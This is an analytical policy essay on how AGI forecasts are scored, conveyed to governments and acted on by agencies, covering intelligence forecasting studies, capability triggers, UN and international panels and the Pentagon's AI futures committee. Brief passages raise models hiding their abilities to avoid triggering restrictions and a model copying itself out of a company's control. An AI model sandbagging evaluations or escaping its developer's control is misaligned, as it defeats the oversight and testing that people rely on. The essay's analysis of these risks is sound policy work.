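Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The unit averaged 0.074. Giving the overall rate of such events as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240.

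The analysts were too cautious, if anything, especially on hard questions and on questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of this with a formula that pushes each probability *p* away from 50 per cent:

corrected *p* = *p*^2.2 ÷ (*p*^2.2 + (1 − *p*)^2.2)

The correction changes a forecast of 75 per cent, for example, to about 92 per cent. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

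Applying the same correction to AI forecasts would be a serious mistake, because forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. The correction would turn a 15 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 into about 2 per cent. The unit's forecasts also covered no more than about a year, and concerned questions such as whether a country would launch a war within six months. Analysts can get better at such questions by answering hundreds of them, but nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI.

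Forecasts expressed in words rather than numbers are harder to check. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), again found that the analysts had good accuracy but were too cautious. However, Mandel and Barnes could convert only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts into probabilities, so more than two-fifths could not be used to assess the analysts' accuracy.

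IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, tested other ways of forecasting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how it funded five university groups between 2011 and 2015 to compete to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which included some of the paper's authors, won by getting the best Brier score. It trained volunteers to use base rates and resist common biases, and put them into teams. It also identified the people with the best records, the original "superforecasters", and gave their predictions more weight.

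IARPA and ODNI also ran a prediction market on the agencies' classified network from 2010. Participants traded options that paid out if an event happened, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. An option priced at 60 per cent of its payout implied a 60 per cent chance of the event. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, cite research that found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports.

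That finding is disputed. Sixty years after Kent's chart, the reports still did not make their odds clear, so to compare them with the market, the researchers had people read each report and estimate the probability it implied. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions. The readers' personal forecasts, made after they had seen the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market.

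### Why officials seldom used the forecasts

The market had almost no effect on official analysis. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it was running. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use polls like the tournament's in a finished report.

No office wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it and then gave it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mandate. The market's funding expired in 2020.

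To find out what had gone wrong, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, whose jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. They asked how forecasting projects could get past the research stage, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied:

- 60 per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts gained nothing by using the tools, and some may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes.
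- 56 per cent pointed to a lack of interest, mainly among decision-makers who did not see how a probability would help them.
- 48 per cent thought people did not know how accurate the forecasts were.
- 8 per cent, or two people, mentioned difficulty of use, and 8 per cent mentioned opaque methods.

The order of these obstacles is more informative than the exact percentages, because the sample was small, many interviewees already had links to forecasting projects, and the researchers counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of them thought it fitted. Still, the results suggest that a more accurate AI forecast won't persuade officials by itself. About half the interviewees thought evidence of accuracy would help, but more blamed incentives and indifference.

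One interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 per cent or 40 per cent. This is often true. Under the cost-benefit rule, a measure breaks even at a probability of *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*), and one that is worth its cost at 5 per cent is also worth it at 20 or 40. The difference matters when the break-even point lies between the two figures, or when officials are deciding how much to spend. An adviser could therefore avoid much of the argument over AGI dates by first working out the break-even point and checking whether all the experts' estimates fall on the same side of it.

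Several interviewees thought the most promising remedy was a senior "champion" who asked for the forecasts, which would give analysts a reason to supply them. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat such a requirement as a formality.

### Planning for a scenario

Military planners often prepare for events they think are unlikely. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of a conflict over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Planners may disagree about how likely these events are, but they develop responses without waiting for agreement. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, particularly without adequate preparation.

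RAND's reviewers want agencies to treat AI in the same way and to include an early arrival of AGI among the contingencies they plan for. Given the 15 per cent chance by 2027, for example, a planner would assume that a company builds such a system that year instead of writing "very unlikely". The planner would ask which official would find out first, whether the government could test the system before its release, and what legal powers it would have if the test went badly. Officials would then work on the questions that had no answer. Sarma and colleagues note that testing before release requires access to the companies' models and people with the skill to assess them, neither of which a government can arrange quickly.

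Plans for hard cases are often useful in easier ones, and making them counters the habit of preparing only for the future that seems most comfortable. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends a more systematic version called Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test a proposed policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. People who disagree about the odds can still agree that a policy fails in a particular future.

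The approach can also expose a plan's hidden assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive. In one of RAND's examples, strict near-term safety requirements assume that powerful AI is close. Waiting to see what happens to jobs before changing policy assumes there will be time to react.

The comparison with defence is limited because a planner who works on Taiwan knows the geography and a good deal about the forces involved, while nobody knows what the first AGI will look like. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that AI's abilities are uneven, so a system might write code at expert level but fail at elementary physical reasoning. Planners who prepare for an all-round artificial worker might overlook a narrower system that is dangerous in one field.

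Planners also can't avoid probability. They don't have the staff to prepare for every plausible scenario, and an agency with forty AI scenarios has probably not prioritised any of them. Whoever chooses which scenarios to prepare for will rely on some view of what is likely, even if no one writes it down. Kent saw a similar problem. He wanted analysts to save the plain word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. But he warned that the word would lose this effect if analysts dulled their readers with too many possibilities of little consequence.

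### Forecasts that compare policies

Neither a probability nor a scenario tells an official how much good a policy would do. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend *conditional forecasts*, which estimate how an outcome would change under different decisions. If forecasters give a serious AI accident a 20 per cent chance without compulsory testing and a 15 per cent chance with it, testing would prevent a quarter of the expected loss:

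*r* = 1 − (0.15 ÷ 0.20) = 0.25

That figure can go straight into the cost-benefit rule.

Conditional forecasts have their own problems. If Congress makes testing compulsory, the forecast of what would happen without it can never be scored. Careless wording can also make a good policy look harmful. Forecasters might assume that Congress would require testing only after a frightening incident, when danger was already high. They could then give a higher chance of an accident with testing than without it, and an official might conclude that testing causes accidents. The question has to make clear that everything else stays the same.

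In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition to turn forecasts into something closer to ministerial advice. It gave entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects including AI agents, effects on the workforce and autonomous weapons. It also gave them a four-page template similar to the papers that officials give political leaders. Entrants chose a leader to advise, set out the options and recommended one. The organiser imagined an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

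The competition drew 29 entries, including one with advice on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and another with advice on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons. Judges with backgrounds in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded the entries, and the organiser planned to help the people who wrote the best ones reach decision-makers.

The organiser thinks that most AI safety work identifies and publicises problems, and that outsiders could achieve more by drafting the advice or even the law. That is plausible, since a finished draft saves a busy department work. So far the competition has shown that people will write this kind of paper when given a template, but it does not test whether doing so achieves more. The organiser announced no government decision based on an entry, and no comparison group wrote advice without forecasts.

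### Triggers and if-then commitments

A trigger lets people who disagree about dates agree on a plan. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both promise to take a specific action if AI passes a specific test. Such a promise, called an *if-then commitment*, needs an observable condition, a stated action, and someone responsible for carrying it out.

AI companies already have policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. Mengesha cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk thresholds and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels.

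For governments, Sarma and colleagues offer two examples:

1. AI systems show that they can complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks without human help.
2. AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research.

Either event would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far off, but RAND's reviewers do not propose that it should automatically start anything else. They caution against "trip wires" because thresholds are hard to set in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. These objections are fair, but a trigger that starts only a reassessment can lead to another study instead of institutional action.

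Different policies also need different triggers. RAND's reviewers would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They would base help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages, but governments must build the systems to deliver that help beforehand. Congress can't set up a retraining system or pay for better unemployment insurance in the month after a wave of layoffs.

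### Can anyone tell when a trigger is met?

RAND's software trigger is beyond the range of the best-known measurement. METR says it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. If "several weeks" means at least two, the trigger is at 80 working hours. Getting from 16 to 80 hours takes about 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. During that time, an official relying on METR's present tasks could not tell whether the threshold was a year away or already passed. METR can write longer tasks, but it must also time people doing them, which is slow and expensive for multiweek projects.

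RAND's trigger also lacks a success rate. METR's headline time horizons are for tasks that AI completes half the time, and horizons are much shorter at 80 per cent success, so a system could meet the 50 per cent standard long before the 80 per cent one. A clumsier wording would be much harder to dispute: "AI completes 80-hour projects from a secret set of tasks at least half the time, according to an independent tester."

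Whether the research trigger has been met depends on what people count. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 AI workdays for every human workday puts AI's share at 85 per cent (5.7 ÷ 6.7). On that measure, one leading company has passed the threshold. If researchers instead count projects in which AI chose the question and judged the answer, the share may be far below half. Sarma and colleagues think companies may be reluctant to collect or share the data because of competition and possible regulation.

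Ordinary benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. If a government had set a trigger at 90 per cent, models could have stayed just below it while improving greatly in ways the test no longer measured.

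A high score may also be misleading. Researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing MMLU answer option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. Companies can influence results too. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had funded. Both companies benefited from high scores, but if a high score triggered burdensome restrictions, companies would have a reason to want a low one, and testers would have to watch for models that hid their abilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testers who keep some questions secret and replace others often, which would help limit both prior exposure to the test and company influence.

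### Who acts when a trigger is met

Even a perfectly measured trigger has no effect unless someone is required to respond to it. RAND's reviewers observe that AI has already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years ago, including professional examinations, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They offer two triggers of their own but name no agency that would have to act on them.

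Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. Each company's policy covers only its own models and treats each hazard separately, so it is unclear who would do what if a cyberattack disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems, or if a model copied itself out of a company's control without becoming more capable. Companies, infrastructure operators and regulators have no agreed procedure for raising the alarm, do not know how the others would react, and might first discuss these questions during a crisis. Companies' commitments can also weaken one another. Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them.

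Uncertainty about thresholds also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay into a common fund to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to avoid the disaster. Players in a game are a rough guide to companies and governments, but the same reasoning applies, because nobody wants to accept the drawbacks of caution if the others may not join in.

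The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of AI emergency scenarios, chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. For instance, if three agencies each expected a fourth to shut down a compromised data centre, they would find out before the emergency.

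To discourage empty promises, the authority could offer lighter regulation or access to public computing power to participants with good plans. Participants could also post bonds, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, that companies or officials might take control of the choice of scenarios, and that a full registry might create false confidence. Without enforcement, nobody could guarantee compliance. Mengesha proposes starting anyway, with willing participants in one country or industry, and holding regular exercises. That seems sensible, since exercises are cheap and would quickly show which plans organisations could not carry out.

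The financial penalties would probably work better on companies than on government. A developer that ignored its own trigger would lose money, but an agency that did the same would only return public money to the public. For an agency, the nearest equivalent is a statute that names the trigger, the office responsible and the deadline. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed took the same view of forecasting tools, saying, "Unless it's in law, it's too loose."

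## The routes by which estimates reach governments

Governments learn about the future of AI from scientific panels, their own intelligence agencies, AI companies and events that policy groups arrange. These routes differ in who starts them, who reads the results and how often they arrive. Almost none of these routes requires a government to reply.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments could comment on the text but could not overrule the experts, who had full discretion over the content.

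In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the experts thought it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Those possibilities cover nearly every outcome, so the statement can hardly be wrong, but it is of little use to a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preparing for each. "Plausible" is not in the US intelligence agencies' table of likelihood terms, and it can cause the same confusion as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility".

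The experts may have had nothing much more precise to offer. The forecasts of rapid acceleration that they cite appear to come from the pilot study, which had only 18 participants. Their statement suits scenario planning better than the cost-benefit rule because it describes three futures to prepare for but gives no probabilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, so a government can ignore it without formally rejecting anything. Its annual schedule is another weakness, as lead writers Bengio, Clare and Prunkl admit in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

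### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by consensus in August 2025, as a standing body. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the UN's published FAQ. No more than two members may have the same nationality, and the United States and China each have two. The members' three-year term ends in February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington office.

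Each year the UN's scientific panel on AI reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and presents the result to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states. It can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. But the panel cannot prescribe policy, and the Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything. The panel's findings therefore have no practical effect until a national government adopts them.

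The rule against prescribing policy probably helped the resolution pass by consensus, because countries that disagree about how to regulate AI can still accept the same account of the evidence. The panel's restriction to the "non-military domain" is harder to apply. A model that is good at finding flaws in software interests armies as well as banks, and it is not obvious how the panel can assess the danger to banks while leaving out the danger to armies.

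The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The UN had billed the July publication as the panel's inaugural annual report, but the first comprehensive report is to follow in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

A year is a long time by the panel's own figures. Its members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Over 12 months, the length would grow by:

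- 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times, if it doubles every seven months
- 2^(12/4), or 8 times, if it doubles every four months

If that rate continues, the panel's members write, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Their executive summary does not give a year for "soon" or a date for AGI. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. This is a serious problem for a panel that reviews existing research, because others have to do the research first.

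The preliminary report is probably most useful to governments that have few other sources. It cites a UN trade agency's count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also states that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Officials in those countries now have a free summary from 40 specialists, which officials in Washington can weigh against a good deal of competing advice.

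### How independent the panels are

Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The UN provides a secretariat but does not review or approve the panel's findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The rules on the UN's website address part of this complaint but do not specify whether outsiders can see members' disclosures.

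Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, thinks the UN's AI panel can give governments a common body of evidence only if it balances independence and expertise with political legitimacy (*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). A panel chosen purely for technical expertise would draw heavily on the few countries that build advanced models, and other governments might then have little reason to trust it.

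The panels are also not independent of each other. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He is well qualified for both jobs, but officials should not treat agreement between the two bodies about a risk as two separate teams reaching the same answer.

The rule against prescribing policy does not apply to everyone who presents the findings. In the release announcing the preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres urged all leaders to use the evidence to act together "and without delay". Ressa said that the risks "to our species" were too high. Many officials will have read the release and not the report, and so received a more urgent message than the panel itself is allowed to deliver.

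### What the intelligence agencies tell Congress

The law requires American intelligence agencies to report every year on threats to national security. Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, presented the latest *Annual Threat Assessment* to the Senate in March alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI and two other agencies. The agencies' assessment therefore reaches Congress even in years when no one has taken an interest in the subject, which is not true of most forecasts.

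About one of the 34 pages in U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) covers AI, and much of that page concerns competition. The agencies write that AI leadership gives the United States a first-mover advantage, which other powers' progress is challenging. They call China the most capable competitor and list its strengths as a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad. A separate paragraph covers advanced chips, because so few places can make them.

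They treat AI as more than a race. They note that armed forces have used it to influence targeting in recent conflicts, and that it could help design weapons or make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They want careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before such systems are widely deployed, and call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They do not say how likely a loss of control is, or when it might become a serious danger.

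The assessment gives no AGI timeline and does not mention AGI. The only year on its AI page is 2030, by which China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI. A hurried reader could easily confuse this policy target with the forecasts that put AGI at around 2030.

The agencies say that they concentrate on threats during the next year, but this doesn't fully explain why they omit AGI, because they look much further ahead on other subjects. They expect the number of missiles that could strike the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. In the section on quantum computing, directly after the one on AI, they discuss a quantum computer able to break current encryption, which nobody has built yet. They explain what it would threaten and admit that the timeframe is unclear. They could have written a similar paragraph about AGI, even if they could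 say only that experts disagree by decades about when it might arrive.

The AI page also contains no terms such as "probably" or "almost certainly". The rest of the assessment uses them often, as one would expect from the directive on analytic standards. The statement that AI's impact "will increase during the coming years" is surely true but cannot be scored as a forecast. A member of Congress who relies on this document will therefore learn that AI matters and that China is competing for it, but will find no estimate of when more powerful systems might arrive.

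The National Intelligence Council, part of the Director of National Intelligence's office, prepared the assessment with the other agencies. It also offers policymakers additional information in a classified setting, but outsiders cannot know whether that includes a forecast for AGI.

Until 2025 the council also produced *Global Trends*, a public report with a much longer horizon, which for more than two decades had looked years ahead at subjects from migration to pandemics. Gabbard closed the office that wrote it, according to *Gabbard Axes Intel Report on Future US Threats* (Swanson, 2025), which drew on *New York Times* reporting. Her office said the latest draft had broken professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Gregory Treverton, who once chaired the council and led the 2017 edition, regretted the closure and said the work had helped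 analysts develop their methods.

The public cannot check the complaint about standards without seeing the draft. The closure removed the most natural place for American intelligence to publish a judgement about AI in the 2030s. The administration also disbanded the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, another group that studied the long term. Congress has since required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, which may fill part of the gap.

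### Has the CIA stopped contributing to joint assessments?

In November 2026, news organisations reported that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council. These assessments bring the agencies' views together in one document, so a president does not have to work out why the CIA and the Pentagon disagree. The claim seems broadly right about 2025 but too strong for late 2026.

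An earlier version came out shortly before Gabbard left office at the end of June. Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* attributes it to a US official and three people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said the CIA had stopped contributing to certain assessments, including some on the conflict with Iran. The dispute was over a task force Gabbard had set up in April 2025. The CIA's leaders thought it was evading the normal rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while her officials said the CIA was blocking the task force's access.

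The November account, in NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, draws on eight current and former officials and other people briefed on the matter. It reports without qualification that the CIA withdrew and that the withdrawal continued after Gabbard left. A fuller version of the same article, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, dates the withdrawal to 2025 and quotes a US intelligence official as saying the CIA had begun co-authoring some of the council's assessments again in recent months.

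A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in providing assessments through the council. An agency can comment on a draft without helping to write it, so the spokesperson did not quite deny the withdrawal. The CIA most likely withdrew from much of this work in 2025 and has since partly returned. The sources for the withdrawal are all anonymous, and the articles appear to come from one news agency, Reuters, so the later ones add detail to the first but do not independently confirm it.

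The officials gave Iran as their example, and nothing in their account shows that the dispute deprived the government of an assessment of AI. The dispute could still affect one. The Director of National Intelligence now leads the White House task force on AI, and the council is the obvious place for him to get a view that all the agencies share. If the CIA takes part in only some of the council's work, the task force might have to assess Chinese laboratories' capabilities without a judgement that the CIA has endorsed.

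Two former officials and a current one told the same reporters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. They did not say which subjects the analysts avoid, so AI may or may not be one of them. But if an analyst does not write down a forecast for this reason, nobody outside the agency will know that it is missing. Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress in June 2025 and again in January 2026, after accusing lawmakers of leaks. A legal duty to deliver one report a year did not prevent these pauses in the other reports.

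### Companies with direct access

AI companies can give their forecasts to governments directly, without waiting for an annual report. Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It did so while officials were still drafting the AI Action Plan, when a forecast has the best chance of influencing a plan. In December 2026, administration officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI.

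Nobody has to check a company's forecast before it reaches an official. The company can leave out the probability, choose its own definition of powerful AI and omit the views of researchers who disagree. An official who hears the forecast in a meeting often has no written record to examine afterwards.

A government that refused to listen to companies would lose its best-informed source. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations preliminary report, so few public laboratories can repeat the work. The panel adds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. AI products do not face independent assessment as thorough as that for drugs and aircraft, although several governments now have their own testing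 bodies.

The scientific panels can also depend on companies for much of what they know, even if they are free of government control. If a developer keeps its most capable model for internal use and publishes nothing about it, neither panel can review the evidence, but the developer's chief executive can still describe the model to a minister in private.

An official can check a company's forecast fairly easily by asking the company to put it in writing, with a definition of what it is predicting and a probability for each date, and then showing it to someone with no stake in the answer. A company that is confident in its forecast loses little by agreeing.

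### Events for policymakers

Policy groups also bring experts to the legislature, as they did for the roundtable at the US Capitol that the Federation of American Scientists described in January 2026. No government body had to reply to it, and there is no fixed date for another. The Future of Life Institute co-organised and funded it, and the organisers of such events have a large say in who speaks and what they discuss.

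The roundtable produced a list of recommended actions, including its "no-regrets" actions. The scientific panels' rules prevent them from offering such a list, though an official with a decision to make will usually find one more helpful than another review of the evidence. Unfortunately, the bodies with the best safeguards against bias are not allowed to make recommendations, while campaigners and companies can recommend whatever they like.

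### Speed and independence

| Route | Who starts it | Main readers | How often | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Policymakers in many countries | Yearly, with occasional updates | No |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | All UN member states | Yearly, with up to two updates to the General Assembly and optional briefs | No |
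| *Annual Threat Assessment* | Congress, by law | Congress and the public | Yearly | No, but the agencies must deliver it |
| Company briefing or submission | The company, or a government that asks for its views | The officials it meets or writes to | At any time | No |
| Capitol roundtable | Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute | Congress and its staff | Once | No |

Company briefings are the fastest of these routes, but they come from people with money at stake. The scientific panels are better protected from such interests, but they publish slowly. If Anthropic's forecast is correct, powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, and the UN panel's first comprehensive report may come out too late to warn of it. If the forecast is wrong, a government that acted on it at once may have spent heavily because of a company's mistake, and would have done better to wait for the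 panel.

The *Annual Threat Assessment* only partly fits this pattern. It is as slow as the panels, and the intelligence officials who write it work for a president with strong views about AI. But they aren't trying to sell shares, and they may have secret information about foreign laboratories that no scientist or American company can match. The law requires them to send the report to Congress but lets them say almost nothing about when AGI might arrive.

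An official who receives estimates by several routes may also be getting the same evidence several times. The UN panel's doubling time of four to seven months matches METR's measurements of software tasks, which the panel's report cites. RAND's reviewers used METR's work as well, and the Forecasting Research Institute based a survey question on the same kind of measurement. These can look like three independent findings, but a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all of them.

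Slow bodies can sometimes work faster without giving up their independence, as the *International AI Safety Report* has shown with its updates. The UN panel can publish a brief on any non-military subject it chooses, so it could examine a company's forecast within weeks if enough of its 40 part-time members could spare the time. The White House has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, which could serve a similar purpose in the United States. Governments would not have to respond to such reviews, but officials would have a second opinion in time to use it.

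## How an agency's mandate shapes its response to the same estimate

Suppose the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Congressional Budget Office all accept that AGI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039. Pentagon officials will want to know whether China could build it first. Commerce officials will think about testing models and controlling chip sales, while the budget office's economists will wonder whether to raise their growth projections. All of them could be reading the forecast correctly. They respond differently because they have different *mandates*, the duties and powers that law or a superior gives an agency.

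### Why officials in different agencies disagree

Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, *Essence of Decision* (1971), is the usual starting point. Allison argued that government policy often results from bargaining between officials with different jobs, so it may not match what any of them wanted. The phrase usually attached to the theory, "where you stand depends on where you sit", means that officials' positions tend to follow from the offices they hold.

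In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson described how people who work together in an agency for years come to share a view of what their real work is. He called this a sense of mission when they also believe in it. It helps them do that work well, but they put less energy into duties that don't fit. Their leaders may turn down a new duty if it would mean sharing control with a rival.

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that this kind of theory underestimates presidents' power. A president chooses the heads of agencies, decides whose advice to hear, and can overrule any of them with enough effort. If an agency neglects a danger for years, the president may not mind. Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders avoid responsibility for their choices.

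Allison's and Wilson's arguments imply that agencies under the same president will treat the same AGI estimate differently, and Krasner's implies that they will change course quickly when the White House wants them to. Both happened in the United States in 2026.

### When an agency acts

The cost-benefit rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* tests whether a measure is worth taking for society as a whole. An agency has a narrower version. It acts when

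*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *b* the avoided loss that its mandate lets it count, and *c* the cost to its own budget. Dividing *c* by *b* gives the agency's threshold, the probability above which it will act.

Here is an illustration with invented figures. A disaster has a 15 per cent chance of happening, and a testing programme that costs 5 would avoid a loss of 100. The expected benefit is 0.15 × 100 = 15, three times the cost, so society should pay for the programme. But three agencies share responsibility for the problem, and each can count only part of the loss:

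| Invented agency | Avoided loss it can count | Expected benefit at *p* = 0.15 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 20 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Commerce | 25 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Infrastructure | 30 | 4.50 | 0.17 |

The programme costs 5, so none of the three agencies acts, even though they all have the forecast and the arithmetic right. Their shares also add up to only 75, so a quarter of the loss falls outside every mandate.

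If new evidence doubled the probability to 30 per cent, the programme would be worth 6 to the defence agency, 7.5 to the commerce agency and 9 to the infrastructure agency. Each would then be willing to pay for it alone, but they might buy the same programme three times, or each might wait for another to pay.

Sharing the cost works much better. At the original 15 per cent, a third of the cost is about 1.7, which is less than the benefit to any of the three agencies, but somebody has to arrange the split. Congress could also give one agency extra money for the purpose. That would reduce *c* to almost nothing for that agency, which would then act on forecasts that the others ignore.

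A legal duty can add a penalty *d*, such as an unpleasant hearing, for officials who fail to deliver something. They will then deliver it when *p* × *b* + *d* > *c*. If *d* is large enough, they will do so even when they think the forecast is nonsense. But the penalty applies only to what the law orders, so it gives them no extra reason to do more.

Agencies don't literally make this calculation, and outsiders can't observe *b*. Officials also care about blame, reputation and jurisdiction, which the rule mostly leaves out. The rule is still useful for checking proposed reforms, because a better forecast changes only *p*, and in many cases the problem is *b* or *c*.

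### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has explicitly required the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. A Senate bill by Rounds (2025) proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The proposal became law in December 2025 as section 1535 of the defence authorisation act, which gave the committee a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

Its members are certainly senior enough. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and the second-in-command of each military service has a seat, along with four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. The law reserves no seat for another department. According to the text in AGORA, the committee must:

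- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI
- analyse forecasts of the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect commanders
- produce a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, covering human control, money and staff
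- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it

Two of these duties concern adversaries, three concern the Pentagon's own use of AI, and one concerns the forecast itself. None clearly covers a disaster that began with an American company's model and harmed only civilians. In the rule's terms, the committee's *b* is large but almost entirely military.

The law also leaves AGI undefined. An earlier version referred to systems that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The committee therefore has to choose its own definition before it can analyse any forecasts, and in the surveys of AI researchers, a change of wording can move the forecast date by decades.

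The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public material as of 30 June showing that the committee had been set up or had met. The law does not require an announcement, so the committee may have been meeting privately. Even if it started promptly, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027.

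Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send junior colleagues instead, who could write an adequate report but leave the difficult disagreements for later. The rule predicts this when *d* attaches to a report and *c* comes out of existing funds. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders can at least see how seriously it took the job.

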